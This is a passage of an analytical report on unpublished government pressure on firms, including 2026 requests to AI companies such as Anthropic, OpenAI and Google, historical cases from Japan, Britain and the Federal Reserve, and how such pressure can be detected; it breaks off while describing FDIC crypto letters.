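# Unpublished government pressure on AI firms: how it works, how it is detected and what it means for verification

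## What informal state pressure is

Informal state pressure is any attempt by officials to change a firm's conduct without a published, legally binding rule or order. For example, a central bank governor might telephone the heads of the largest banks and ask them to lend less, or a minister might write privately to a software company to ask for changes to a product. Very different kinds of government use this kind of pressure, partly because a request is quicker to make than a law and easier to drop. Officials used it in finance and industry long before they were asked to supervise artificial intelligence (AI).

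AI has made informal pressure more important. In June 2026, Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" in the United States, in which the government shapes the industry by intervening in single companies and publishes few standards. Informal pressure also matters between states. A state that promises others to limit what its AI firms build may do so through private instructions, which the other states cannot read when they check whether it has kept its promise.

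Law is public, and courts can enforce it. Government pressure is informal if it lacks either feature, so the term covers both requests without legal force and binding orders that the government keeps private. A firm that receives a published order knows its terms, can challenge it, and can see whether its competitors received the same one.

Published recommendations are harder to distinguish from informal pressure. A ministry that posts good-practice advice for a whole industry, and leaves each firm free to ignore it, is only advising. The advice becomes pressure when officials raise it with particular firms and make clear that they expect a result, such as a reply, a report or a change by a certain date. Some texts are borderline and could be classed as either.

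In lobbying, by contrast, firms try to change what the government does. Pressure and lobbying can happen in the same meeting. Axios reported that the heads of AI companies talked with President Trump at the G7 summit in June 2026 about a possible global forum for AI standards. Readers of that report cannot tell who was pressing whom. Proof of a meeting is therefore weak evidence of pressure unless someone also knows what the officials asked for.

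### The main national forms

In Japan and China, "window guidance" means instructions without legal force that a central bank or regulator gives privately to firms. The Bank of Japan used it to limit commercial banks' lending, and the "window" was the counter where those banks borrowed from it. Chinese regulators use window guidance well beyond banking. A Taipei Times story about computer chips defines it as "instructions without the force of law".

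Japan also has a wider category, administrative guidance, which the *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993) defines. In the English version on the government site Japanese Law Translation, the definition covers "guidance, recommendations, advice, or other acts by an administrative organ" that seek "certain actions or inactions on the part of specified persons". The organ must be pursuing an administrative aim within its remit, and the acts must not be "dispositions", the Act's word for formal exercises of public authority.

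Other articles of the Act limit how officials may make such requests. Compliance must be voluntary, and officials may not treat a firm worse for refusing. An official who cannot or will not use a licensing power also may not force compliance by making a show of having it. Legislators probably included this last ban because officials had used the tactic, which is one way a voluntary request can stop being voluntary.

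Economists use the term "moral suasion" for official efforts to persuade banks or firms without a legal order. The term is somewhat misleading, because the persuader is usually a central bank, which often lends to the banks or supervises them. Jawboning, the American term, means pressing private firms through talk, publicity or implied threats. In a standard example, President Kennedy publicly attacked US Steel's price rise in April 1962, and the company reversed it within days. Much jawboning happens in the open because it relies on public criticism.

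In China a regulator may summon a firm to a regulatory interview, or *yuetan*. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services* (2015) set out the procedure for online news providers. After a serious violation, officials meet the person in charge to give a warning, point out problems or order a correction. Other agencies have copied the practice and set a lower threshold for using it. Under the drug-safety interview rules of Yunnan province's drug regulator (*药品安全责任约谈办法*, 2023), officials can call in the legal representative or head of a firm whose products carry a safety risk. They can also interview local governments and local drug regulators that have neglected their duties. These rules are public, but outsiders learn what officials demanded in a particular interview only if one of the parties discloses it.

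The American is-informed letter looks least like informal pressure, because it rests on a formal legal power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, can use such a letter to tell a particular company that it needs a licence to export something, without first publishing a rule. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Harvard Law Review blog, 2026) describes the letters as confidential. According to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026), the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, and they often precede broader public restrictions.

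### Four degrees of record

For anyone trying to find out about a request, its national label matters less than the trace it leaves. There are roughly four possibilities:

- Spoken only: an official makes the request in a meeting or by telephone and hands over no document.
- Written but sent privately: a letter or notice goes to the firm, and outsiders do not know of it.
- Known to exist but withheld: someone has disclosed the instruction, but the public cannot read the text.
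- Published but not binding: anyone can read the text, and it has no legal force of its own.

The same instruction can pass through several of these in a week. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, restricting foreign access to two of them. Anthropic announced and described the order that day, but the government published nothing. Bloomberg printed the letter on 16 June, as the Harvard Law Review essay recounts. Until then, outsiders had only Anthropic's summary of it.

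Informal state pressure usually leaves a written record that is not published. In Japan, a firm that receives oral guidance can generally ask for it in writing. American export officials face a similar requirement, at least for advanced chips and supercomputers. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires them to follow any oral notice to a company with a signed written one within two working days. Even where no such rule applies, a manager who receives a demand from a ministry has to explain it to colleagues, which tends to produce an email or minutes. Purely spoken instructions surely exist, but the usual obstacle for an outsider is getting access to a document in a ministry's or company's files.

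### Two public requests to AI firms

India's government has applied informal pressure through a public text that was not binding, at least on paper. On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). It said platforms should offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India", and should label the output as possibly wrong. The ministry asked platforms to comply immediately and submit a status report within 15 days. It also reminded them that breaches of India's existing information technology law could lead to prosecution.

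The advisory followed a dispute between the ministry and Google over its Gemini model, according to *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), a briefing by the law firm JSA. JSA also reported that two ministers then said the advisory was not binding and that start-ups were exempt. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law and that the ministry did not define terms such as "untested" and "Indian Internet".

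The March text could still expose firms to legal risk. In February 2024 the government told India's upper house that an earlier advisory, on deepfakes, directed platforms to carry out duties they already had under the country's binding IT Rules, and that failing to do so would breach the Rules (Rajya Sabha, 2024). The March text worked in the same way, opening with a complaint that platforms were neglecting those duties. An advisory of this kind creates no offence, but it shows a firm which of its acts the ministry may treat as an offence under existing law, and a cautious legal department will read it that way. The permission requirement did not fit this pattern, since it went beyond reminding firms of an existing duty.

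On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reported that the new version dropped the requirements to get permission and submit a status report, kept the one to label AI-generated content, and still asked for immediate compliance. The first version's 15-day deadline for the reports would have been 16 March, a day after the ministry withdrew the demand.

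Both versions of the advisory went to eight named services, including Facebook, WhatsApp, Google (for Gemini) and Microsoft (for OpenAI), which distinguishes them from general advice to an industry. It also means they were only loosely "published". *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India*, by the law firm Khaitan & Co, says only that the ministry "reportedly" issued the March text, and the public learned of it largely through circulated copies.

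Japan's dealings with OpenAI in October 2025 left less of a public record. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had released Sora 2, a tool that makes videos from text instructions, on 30 September, and users soon made many videos of familiar anime characters with it. Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025) reported that the Cabinet Office made a request to the company on Monday 6 October and that a minister, Minoru Kiuchi, announced it that Friday. The request was private for most of that week, and Kiuchi described it publicly only in general terms. Engadget's *Japan asks OpenAI not to infringe on 'irreplaceable' manga and anime content* quotes him as asking the company not to do anything "that could constitute copyright infringement".

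Two days later the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, was much more specific on television. He said the government had asked OpenAI to obtain copyright holders' consent in advance, rather than leaving them to object afterwards as it had been doing (The Japan Times, 2025). The government had also asked for a way for copyright holders to have material deleted, and Taira said OpenAI had complied with that request. He added that there should be a way to pay copyright holders. It is not clear from the press reports whether the two ministers were describing one request or several, which is the weakness of knowing an instruction only through officials' summaries.

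The Japanese government had little it could threaten OpenAI with. According to heise online's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos*, the request had no binding legal basis, and Japan's new AI Promotion Act lets the government consider countermeasures but provides no penalties.

### Legal force and publicity are separate questions

A government instruction can be binding without being public, as the is-informed letter is, or public without being binding, as India's advisory was.

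| | Text public | Text private |
|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | Statute, published regulation or order | Is-informed letter |
| Not binding | India's advisories of March 2024 | Window guidance |

Informal state pressure covers every cell of the table except the top left. An analyst who hears of an instruction should therefore ask about its legal basis and its publicity separately, because knowing one does not establish the other.

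*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an account by the law firm Mayer Brown, classifies the Anthropic letter as an is-informed letter. The letter required a licence for any export of the company's Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even one on Anthropic's own staff. While the text was private, Just Security could only infer from press reports which statute the Commerce Department had "most likely" used.

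Once the letter was published, readers could see that it cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, yet applied to all foreign nationals. The Harvard Law Review essay also questions whether letting someone send prompts to a model counts as "exporting" it, since the user never receives the model itself, and calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". By 23 June a company had filed a lawsuit making a similar argument. Anthropic, however, had announced the shutdown on the day the letter was issued, before outsiders could examine the order's legality. Secrecy thus helped the order take effect despite its uncertain legal basis.

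The cases also show that knowing about an instruction may not be enough to know its effect. India's first advisory survives in full, but the ministry dropped its central demand so quickly that it is hard to tell whether any platform would have sought permission. In Japan, a minister vouched for OpenAI's compliance on deletion, but the company was already facing a backlash over copyright and might have acted anyway. In China, according to the Taipei Times, some AI firms kept buying American chips after regulators had privately discouraged it. A firm can also guess what officials want and change course before anyone asks. An outside observer therefore has to determine both whether an instruction existed and whether it changed what firms did, and evidence that settles one question may be useless for the other.

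## Why firms obey requests that are not law

A request without legal force usually comes from people who hold legal powers over the firm. The ministry that asks a steelmaker to cut output may also issue the permits for its coal, and the supervisor who telephones a bank may later rule on its next merger. Firms obey informal requests mostly because of these other decisions. Economists have a simple way to set out the firm's calculation, which also helps to judge whether a known instruction changed what a firm did.

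### The compliance condition

A firm has reason to comply with a request when

C < (Δp × L) + F

C is the cost of complying, such as lost sales or a delayed product. Δp is the chance of an adverse official decision if the firm refuses minus the chance if it complies. A firm that expects to lose its licence either way has a Δp of zero, so obeying does not protect the licence. L is the loss that the adverse decision would bring. F is the value of any favour the firm expects in return, discounted for the chance that officials never deliver it.

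Suppose a request would cost a firm 40 million to carry out, refusing adds a 10% chance of losing licences worth 500 million, and officials offer nothing in return. The expected loss from refusing is 50 million, so the firm complies. Then a rival refuses the same request and officials do nothing. The firm lowers its estimate of the added chance to 5%, which cuts the expected loss to 25 million, so it refuses too. The break-even chance is 8%. At 5%, officials could still get the firm to comply by offering a favour worth more than 15 million.

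The economist J. T. Romans argued similarly in *Moral Suasion as an Instrument of Economic Policy* (1966) that suasion works if officials can make refusing worse for a firm than complying. Romans added that the number of firms must be small, because officials must be able to spot those that refuse. The Bank of England had five large banks to persuade, but the Federal Reserve faced far too many banks for this to work and had to rely on legal controls.

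Δp is the firm's own estimate, and it can be far too high or too low. It also changes with news about other firms, which gives officials a reason to react harshly to the first open refusal. It also gives them a reason to make requests in private, because a firm that never hears of its rivals' refusals has no reason to lower its estimate.

C also depends on what other firms do. If every steelmaker cuts output, prices rise and each recovers part of what it lost, but a steelmaker that cuts alone loses customers to the others. Officials can therefore make a request easier to accept by assuring each firm that its rivals have received it too, which a firm can rarely check when the requests are private.

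Many firms do part of what officials ask. Suppose the 40 million request has an easy half costing 10 million and a hard half costing 30 million, and doing the easy half cuts the added risk from 10% to 4%.

| What the firm does | Cost of complying | Expected loss from the remaining risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0 | 50 million | 50 million |
| Does the easy half | 10 million | 20 million | 30 million |
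| Does everything | 40 million | 0 | 40 million |

The firm does best to stop halfway, because the hard half of the request would cost 30 million and reduce its expected loss by only 20 million. It will also favour the steps that officials can see. Partial compliance is poor evidence that the pressure was weak, since the same threat would have produced full compliance if the hard half had cost less than 20 million.

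A firm with little to lose from government retaliation can refuse a request outright. It will not spend 40 million to please officials whose worst retaliation would cost it 30 million, even if that retaliation is certain. *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?* (Miwa and Ramseyer 2002) describes how Sanko Steamship, a Japanese shipping company, deliberately put itself in this position. The state-run Japan Development Bank offered cheap loans to shipping firms that accepted government controls. In the mid-1950s Sanko announced that it would take no more of these loans. It raised money privately and grew faster than any other firm in the industry, and its market value rose from 3.6 billion yen in 1964 to 514 billion in 1973.

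The condition omits some factors. A firm that would go bankrupt without its licences will pay more than the expected loss to protect them, so it might still comply at a 5% risk. Officials can also threaten managers' careers and reputations separately from the firm's profits.

### Threats, favours and appeals

Taken literally, "moral suasion" is an appeal to conscience, with no threat or reward behind it. Such appeals have some effect in the laboratory. In *Do the Right Thing*, a series of experiments on voluntary contributions to a group, players who read a moral standard, such as the golden rule, gave more than players who read no message or a plain recommendation to give. The increase was temporary unless players could also punish one another. Companies answer to shareholders and have less room for generosity than people in an experiment, so the effect of a bare appeal to a firm probably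 fades even faster.

In Romans's account, economic policy rarely relied on pure appeals. Most suasion carries a stated or implied threat, and the moral language is a politer way of delivering it. If so, compliance depends on Δp and L, and it should collapse once firms stop believing in the threat.

*A Theory of "Moral" Suasion* (1978), by the Canadian economists Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe, treats suasion as an exchange in which commercial banks do what the central bank asks and the central bank does things for them in return. The usual definition at the time attributed the banks' cooperation to altruism or fear of sanctions. No court would enforce the exchange, but each side keeps its word because it expects to deal with the other again. On this view F explains much of the compliance, which can last for years without anyone feeling threatened, as long as the favours continue.

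Postwar Japan offers some support for the exchange view. The American-led occupation had imposed a strict antimonopoly law that industry resented. *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*, a legal history of the conflict, describes how cartels became widely legal or tolerated after the occupation ended in 1952, partly through administrative guidance. Firms that followed guidance to limit output got official cover for an agreement that might otherwise have been a crime, while their customers, who were not part of the bargain, paid higher prices.

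Italy used a mixture of threats and favours. *The sticks and carrots of central banking*, by Asso and Nerozzi, starts from the common observation that in the 1950s and 1960s the Bank of Italy kept money and credit stable without heavy tools such as interest-rate changes or credit ceilings. Historians often attribute this to the "moral suasion" of its governor. But after a reform in 1936 the state owned most of the banking system, so bank managers ultimately worked for the government and had strong reasons to listen to the governor. Those reasons might not apply in a country with private banks.

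It can be hard to tell whether a firm is avoiding a penalty or earning a favour. A bank that has always had cheap central-bank credit will see losing it as a punishment, while a bank that has never had it will see getting it as a reward. The Bank of Japan set lending limits for banks that also borrowed from it, and a bank that complied could be described as avoiding a penalty or earning a favour.

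The same ambiguity affects AI policy in the United States. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to join a voluntary framework in which the government examines the most capable models and helps choose "trusted partners", organisations that may use a model before its general release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that leading firms have good commercial reasons to join, because the scheme would let them help decide who gets the best technology and keep competitors out. On that account, F is large. But a firm might equally join because it fears what the government would do otherwise, and OpenAI's agreement to limit its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request is compatible with both motives.

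### Sumitomo Metal against MITI, 1965

Scholars who believe Japanese guidance was powerful have often relied on a dispute over steel between Sumitomo Metal, one of the country's six major steelmakers, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which oversaw industrial policy.

Demand for steel was weak in early 1965, and the six companies discussed cutting production together. On 12 July their presidents agreed to hold output for July to September at 90% of the rate of the previous October to March. A private agreement would not have been binding and could have led to criminal charges under the antimonopoly law, so the companies asked MITI to endorse it. Sumitomo, which had invested heavily in new plant and exported more than the others, wanted a quota that excluded exports and accepted the cuts reluctantly.

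In November Sumitomo announced that it would stop cooperating, and MITI ordered it to cut production to the level the other five wanted. MITI had no statutory power over steel output, so on 19 November Vice-Minister Shigeru Sahashi said the ministry would use its legal power over trade to limit Sumitomo's imports of coking coal, which steelmakers need for their blast furnaces. Sumitomo replied that if MITI tried to punish it, "we intend immediately to file suit".

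In the standard account, Sumitomo lost. Frank Upham's *Law and Social Change in Postwar Japan* (1987), Miwa and Ramseyer's main target, reports that the company's president visited the heads of the other steelmakers in December and promised future cooperation in return for a minor concession. Other well-known books on the Japanese economy describe much the same ending, and one adds that MITI did restrict the company's coal.

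Miwa and Ramseyer checked the newspapers of the time and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that MITI never cut Sumitomo's coal below what its cartel quota required. A cut to that level would not have hurt the company much. Sumitomo planned to produce about 10% more than its quota, and its two-month reserve would have covered the extra output for about twenty months. To exhaust the reserve in six months, MITI would have had to cut the coal allocation by a third. Sumitomo said that even then it could import pig iron, which needed no permit.

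The settlement in January 1966 largely gave Sumitomo what it had fought for. The company had exceeded its October to December allocation by 88,000 tons, of which 55,000 were exports. The industry disregarded the exports and deducted only the other 33,000 tons from Sumitomo's next allocation. In August the company announced that it would ignore any limits that continued into October, and MITI ended them that month.

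The tonnages make Miwa and Ramseyer's version more convincing than the standard one, since press statements about who had backed down were self-serving. Sumitomo's victory was still incomplete, because it accepted the deduction for domestic sales and rejoined the cartel, at least until the summer. In terms of the compliance condition, Sumitomo's new plant made obeying expensive, the coal reserve kept L small, and the threat of a lawsuit probably reduced Δp. The other five companies had asked for the limits themselves, so their compliance is weak evidence of MITI's power.

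### How strong was Japanese guidance?

Miwa and Ramseyer use the steel dispute to support a broader claim that Japanese politicians never gave officials the means to direct production or investment, because voters did not want an interventionist government. MITI controlled few subsidies, and it was losing the control over imports that it threatened to use against Sumitomo. Unrestricted goods rose from 44% of imports in 1960 to 92% in 1963. At about the time of the steel dispute, the oil refiner Idemitsu Kosan refused to follow an oil cartel. MITI pleaded and negotiated with the company but did not threaten it, and by September 1966 the ministry had abandoned the production limits.

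Japanese courts have ruled against officials who used this kind of pressure. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled that the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had acted illegally when it cited a Cold War agreement among American allies to refuse permits for exports to trade fairs in China. The court held that the foreign exchange law let the ministry refuse permits only for direct economic reasons. Suburban governments later lost several cases for withholding building permits or water from developers who would not make nominally voluntary donations of land or money for schools. The mayor of Musashino, near Tokyo, was criminally convicted for refusing water.

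Following guidance could also be dangerous. In 1980 a court convicted oil refiners of price-fixing, although MITI had helped design and enforce their cartel. The court reasoned that the ministry's advice was not binding, so the refiners could have ignored it. Japan's Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions in 1984. A careful company would have had to add that legal risk to C.

This evidence shows that Japanese firms did not simply obey, but it does not support everything Miwa and Ramseyer conclude from it. Most of the rulings came after the high-growth years they write about, so a steel executive in 1965 could not have relied on them. Litigation was also slow. The builder Yamaki Kentetsu won a ruling against Musashino in 1975 and was still litigating for damages in 1992. A company that needs its permit this year may reasonably decide that winning in court many years later is not worth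 the fight.

The public record is also a biased sample. Sumitomo and Idemitsu are on record because they refused, and companies tend to refuse openly when they think they can win. If another firm received a telephone call, decided it had more to lose than Sumitomo and quietly gave way, the newspapers had nothing to report. Well-documented disputes will therefore make guidance look weaker than it was, while a ministry's own claims of success will make it look stronger. Neither kind of source shows how often firms gave way in silence. To find that out, historians need internal files or data on what firms did.

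### Why officials ask instead of ordering

Officials sometimes make requests because they lack the power to give orders. Miwa and Ramseyer point out that, for most of the industries it oversaw, MITI had no statutory power to punish a firm that refused. They add that regulators in most rich countries act informally even when they do have the power, because it takes fewer resources. The American order on AI is a recent case in which the government lacked the power to compel firms. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have made the framework mandatory without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

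Requests also appeal to governments because they are fast. A statute can take years and a regulation months, but a central bank governor can telephone half a dozen banks in a morning. Canada's Porter Commission, which examined the financial system in the early 1960s, thought the authorities would need moral suasion or formal lending controls in short-run emergencies such as a balance-of-payments crisis, according to the Bank of Canada's *Then and now* (1999). It also recognised that these measures were arbitrary.

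Requests are also easy to withdraw. India's technology ministry demanded that AI firms seek permission, then dropped the demand within two weeks, without a repeal or a vote. Requests are easy to deny too, because an official who only made a suggestion can later describe the result as the firm's own business decision. If the policy goes wrong, the firm takes much of the blame.

Informality makes court review harder, though not impossible. Miwa and Ramseyer argue that a firm can always get before a judge by ignoring the request, which forces the government either to give up or to take a formal step that the firm can challenge. They are right, but the firm must risk losing L before it gets a hearing. Officials have the most power over the firms with the most to lose, and those firms are the least likely to try.

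How burdensome it is to issue a formal order affects whether officials order or ask. *The Choice of Governing Instrument* (Trebilcock, Hartle and colleagues, 1982), a study for the Economic Council of Canada, compares policy tools to goods with prices. If officials dislike openness and public participation, a reform that requires more of both in one tool will lead them to use it less and turn to substitutes. The study is mainly about tools such as taxes, public ownership and regulation, but its reasoning extends naturally to private requests. A law that adds consultation and disclosure to formal rule-making but doesn't cover private requests may well lead officials to make more of them.

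### What informality costs the state

Private requests are often vague because nobody has had to draft a text that would survive a challenge, and this vagueness can lead firms to do more than officials want. The firm in the earlier example faces an expected loss of 50 million if officials decide that it has disobeyed. Following a narrow reading of the request costs it 10 million, and following a broad one costs 40 million. If the firm thinks there is more than a 60% chance that officials meant the broad version, the broad reading is cheaper, even if officials would have accepted the narrow one. Officials may never learn that they got more than they needed, and the public may lose products that nobody meant to stop.

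Discretion also invites favouritism. Just Security notes that the American AI order never defines a trusted partner, and that the law firm A&O Shearman has advised companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of selection. Without criteria, contacts in government become worth paying for, and smaller firms have fewer of them.

Firms that comply with informal requests can end up worse off than those that refuse or cheat, because they bear the cost while the others often face no systematic penalty. Economists have made this complaint about moral suasion since the 1960s. Evasion can be widespread even when the rule is law. In 1950s Japan, a statute barred cotton firms from spinning on unregistered spindles, and MITI allocated the foreign exchange for raw cotton according to registered ones. According to Miwa and Ramseyer, the ministry never managed to enforce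 the ban. Firms traded raw cotton in a resale market, and by 1961 hundreds of tiny firms were producing nearly 15% of the industry's output. An unwritten request would have been even harder to enforce.

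## What opened files show about unpublished guidance

When a firm quietly complies with an official request, the only evidence may be in private papers, such as a central banker's note of a conversation or a bank's circular to its branch managers. Outsiders sometimes see these papers, usually because an archive opens or a court orders an agency to release them.

### The Bank of England's lending requests

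Between 1955 and 1971 the British authorities repeatedly asked banks to limit their lending, usually when a balance of payments deficit had become a crisis. Aikman, Bush and Taylor (2016), in *Monetary Versus Macroprudential Policies*, reconstructed these requests from the Bank of England's bulletins and archive. They also read the archives of several commercial banks, which show what the banks did after receiving a request.

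The limits had no statutory basis. Officials considered a formal directive but dropped the idea because they worried it would change how the Bank of England and the commercial banks dealt with each other. The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, made the first two requests. Later requests were typically letters from the Bank's Governor to the Committee of London Clearing Bankers, which represented the main high-street banks. Other associations got letters too, including those of hire-purchase lenders, over which the Bank had no formal power.

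| Date | What the authorities asked | How they delivered it | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1955 | A "positive and significant reduction" in lending | Chancellor's request | 1 |
| September 1957 | Average lending over the next year no higher than over the last | Chancellor's request | 1 |
| July 1961 | Lending at the end of the year no higher than in June | Governor's letter | 1 |
| May 1965 | Growth of no more than 5% in the year to March 1966 | Governor's letter | 1 |
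| November 1968 | Clearing banks to cut lending to 98% of its November 1967 level by March 1969 | Notice to banks | 1 |
| December 1969 | Banks may let lending grow | Private conversation | 0 |

The first request was vague, and the banks had to understand it as a 10% cut by the end of the year. By 1968 the Bank was setting separate percentages for different groups of banks. It usually also asked them to squeeze households and protect exporters, requests that are harder to quantify.

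Banks usually complied, but the clearing banks repeatedly exceeded the ceiling and blamed customers for drawing on credit already agreed. The Bank penalised them once, announcing in May 1969 that it would halve the interest it paid on special deposits, money the banks had to keep with it, until they complied.

The event in the last row of the table is known only from the archive. On 31 December 1969 a Bank official named Hollom told two of the clearing banks' representatives that the Bank would be content to see lending grow, and he wrote a memo of the talk the next day. The public ceiling had not changed, so anyone relying on published notices would have thought the limit was in force until the authorities set a new one in April 1970. By then the banks had known for three and a half months that it was not.

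The commercial banks' files show how quickly a request reached branch managers. Nine days after the Chancellor's statement of July 1955, Westminster Bank told its branch managers to make no new or larger loans except for a few purposes such as exports and defence. The files also show that Midland Bank went further than the rules required in 1960, when it told its managers to pay attention to hire-purchase orders when making personal loans. These orders set minimum deposits and maximum repayment periods for goods bought on instalments, and did not apply to bank loans.

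### Turning the requests into data

To estimate the effects of the controls, Aikman and colleagues combined them into a single index. They coded each month 1 if a lending ceiling was in force and 0 if not, and added measures of hire-purchase rules, special deposits and a later scheme that penalised fast-growing banks. They scaled each series to average 1 while its tool was in use, summed them and divided the total by its standard deviation.

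The coding loses a lot of detail. The 10% cut of 1955 and the 5% growth allowance of 1965 both count as 1, although the first was far harsher.

Governments tighten credit when the economy is already in trouble, so a fall in lending after a request may have other causes. Aikman and colleagues therefore looked for the part of each change that investors had not expected. They took the share prices of five big banks and the largest hire-purchase lender from old issues of the *Financial Times* and measured how far these moved on the day of each announcement. They used these movements to predict changes in the credit index, then traced what happened to the economy over the next 48 months. They controlled for past economic conditions and for interest-rate and tax changes made at the same time.

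In the main estimate, which covers the years before a 1971 reform abolished the ceilings, a surprise big enough to lower the lenders' share prices by 3% cut bank lending by about 15% after a year. Retail sales fell, manufacturing output barely changed and consumer prices showed no clear response. A second method, which compares share-price swings on policy days with those on other days, gave a similar initial fall in lending that faded sooner. The effect on lending relative to GDP also held when the index left out ceilings, hire-purchase rules or special deposits, one at a time.

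This is good evidence that British credit controls worked on lending, but weaker evidence about secret requests. Investors can react only to news that reaches them, so the method suits announcements better than private conversations like Hollom's. The controls also included hire-purchase orders, which were binding, so the 15% is not the effect of requests alone. The lending figures are totals for all banks and do not show which ones complied.

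### Presidents and the Federal Reserve

Files can also show how often officials met the people they wanted to influence. The best-developed example concerns pressure on a public body, the US central bank, or Federal Reserve (the Fed). An analyst counting meetings between ministers and company executives would face the same problems as one studying the Fed.

*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016. A National Archives employee attached to the White House compiles these minute by minute, and each president's library later makes them available. George H. W. Bush's existed only on paper, so Drechsel consulted them in Texas. In a typical entry, from 19 July 1980, President Carter returns from a Medal of Honor ceremony and meets the Fed's chair, Paul Volcker, for 20 minutes.

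Drechsel found more than 800 interactions between presidents and Fed officials, including phone calls and social events. They lasted 53 minutes on average, and 92% were with the chair. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6. The schedules give the time, the place and usually the people present, but not what anyone said.

For 1971 and early 1972, other files fill that gap. Nixon believed that tight money had helped cost him the 1960 election and did not want a repeat in 1972. In each of the last two quarters of 1971 he had 17 interactions with the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, compared with an average of 3 a quarter for all presidents. Nixon was secretly taping White House conversations when he told his adviser George Shultz in February 1972 that "war is going to be declared" if Burns did not come round. In the autumn of 1971 Burns wrote in his private diary that Nixon had sent him a stern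 letter urging him to expand the money supply. The public could not read the diary until 2008.

These files are better evidence of the pressure than of its effect. Burns wrote that he had reassured Nixon about the money supply, but Drechsel concedes that the diary contains no "smoking gun" showing that Burns changed policy because of Nixon. Drechsel relies partly on the votes of the Fed's policy committee. Between Burns's appointment and Nixon's re-election, 20 of 22 dissenting votes were for tighter policy than the committee adopted. After the re-election, 12 of 17 were for easier policy.

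The votes show that Burns wanted easier money than some colleagues, but this could have been his own view. The economist Robert Hetzel argued in 1998 that Burns blamed inflation on causes such as union power rather than monetary policy. Drechsel replies that Hetzel wrote before the diary came out and did not discuss estimates that the Fed eased much more in late 1971 than economic conditions warranted. This evidence makes political influence likely, though Burns's mistaken theory of inflation could have made him easier to persuade.

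### Separating pressure from ordinary contact

Presidents also talk to the Fed because the economy is in trouble, so a count of meetings mixes pressure with consultation. Drechsel uses a small model to show why this matters. Leaving out the parts that depend on output and inflation, it reduces to two equations:

i = a·x + m

x = b·i + p

Here i is the interest rate and x is the number of meetings. The term m is an ordinary, unforced change in policy, and p is a burst of political pressure. The number a measures how meetings affect the interest rate, and b how the rate affects meetings. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

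i = (a·p + m) / (1 − a·b)

A researcher who sees only interest rates can estimate this mixture but cannot separate p from m. With data on meetings, the researcher can separate them, but only by making an assumption about when pressure drove the meetings.

Drechsel makes that assumption about late 1971. The full statistical model uses six quarterly series, including meetings, interest rates, prices and real GDP. Drechsel defines a pressure shock as one that raises the number of meetings, lowers interest rates and raises prices. The shock must also account for more of the jump in meetings in the second half of 1971 than all other causes combined. The model then estimates how the economy evolves after such a shock and how often similar shocks occurred under other presidents.

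On the main estimate, a shock that adds 10 meetings in a quarter lowers interest rates by about one percentage point and leaves prices about 4% higher after several years, with no clear effect on real GDP. Nixon had 34 interactions with Burns in six months. Half that number, 17, would imply a price level about 7% higher (1.7 × 4%) if all 17 were acts of pressure.

The estimated effect on prices is very uncertain. Drechsel reports that the 68% range lies above zero at several points in time, which is a fairly weak standard. The model also assumes that prices rise in the quarter of the shock and the next one, so the finding is that the rise lasts and grows. Without the assumption about 1971, the estimated effect is centred near zero after three quarters, so the result depends heavily on having read two quarters of history correctly. The effect also weakens when Drechsel leaves out the years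 before 1951, when the Fed was formally less independent.

### Objections to counting meetings

By late 1971, Nixon had just ended the dollar's convertibility into gold and imposed wage and price controls. In *Discussion*, a commentary on an earlier version of Drechsel's paper, Handlan (2024) drew attention to the many shocks of the 1970s. As a check, Drechsel estimated a general "1971 inflationary shock" without the meeting data. Unlike the pressure shock, it raised prices only briefly, which suggests that the meeting data contain some information of their own.

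A count of meetings also gives a confrontation the same weight as a banquet. In late 1965 President Johnson invited the Fed's chair, William McChesney Martin, to his ranch and allegedly assaulted him in an argument over monetary policy, though Martin reportedly did not give in. Drechsel also tried a version that treats pressure as a hidden quantity and meetings as only a noisy sign of it. From the late 1980s, when meetings became rare, its range of estimates almost always includes zero, so the schedules cannot show whether recent presidents put pressure on the Fed.

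Pressure can also bypass meetings. Nixon worked through advisers, and in July 1971 he began a public smear campaign alleging that Burns wanted a higher salary. Drechsel acknowledges that personal meetings are one channel among several. Using them as the only measure can be misleading, as in President Trump's case. His White House schedules are not yet open, and the Fed chairs' less detailed calendars show only 9 interactions with him in his first term. A measure based on the schedules alone would probably place Trump near Clinton.

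Newspaper coverage suggests the opposite. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) counts news articles about politicians' pressure on the Fed over four decades and identifies Trump's two terms as the most prominent episodes of pressure for easier money. This method captures pressure from Congress and pressure made through speeches and social media, but misses pressure that reporters never heard about.

### The FDIC's pause letters

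The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and supervises many banks, wrote privately to some of them about cryptocurrency in 2022. In one letter, quoted by Banking Dive, it said, "We respectfully ask that you pause all crypto asset-related activity." It promised to tell all the banks it supervised once it had decided what it expected of them, but gave no date.

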